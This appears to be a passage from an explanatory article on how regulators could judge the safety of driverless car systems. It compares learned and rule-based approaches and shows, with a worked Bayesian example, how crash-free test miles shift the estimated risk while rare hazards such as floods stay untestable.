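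Such a system could also handle some unusual situations better than Waymo's. If it had learned from many drivers slowing down behind a line of patrol cars, for example, it might handle a police traffic break even if nobody had written a rule for one. Public evidence from driverless fleets doesn't yet show whether these systems are safer or more dangerous. The approaches also differ in degree rather than in kind, since Waymo uses machine learning too. A test with a real chain works for either approach, because the tester doesn't need to know how the software reached its decision.

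For common crashes, a system's own record soon becomes better evidence than the records of other systems. Suppose a regulator thinks, partly because of Waymo's success, that a new system has a 70% chance of being as safe as Waymo's and a 30% chance of being twice as dangerous as human drivers. If the system completes California's 50,000 driverless miles without an injury crash, the chance that it is the more dangerous of the two falls only to 23%. After 800,000 such miles, it falls to about 0.2%. No realistic amount of test driving would show whether the system can safely handle floods or hidden police officers, because the cars would meet too few of them.
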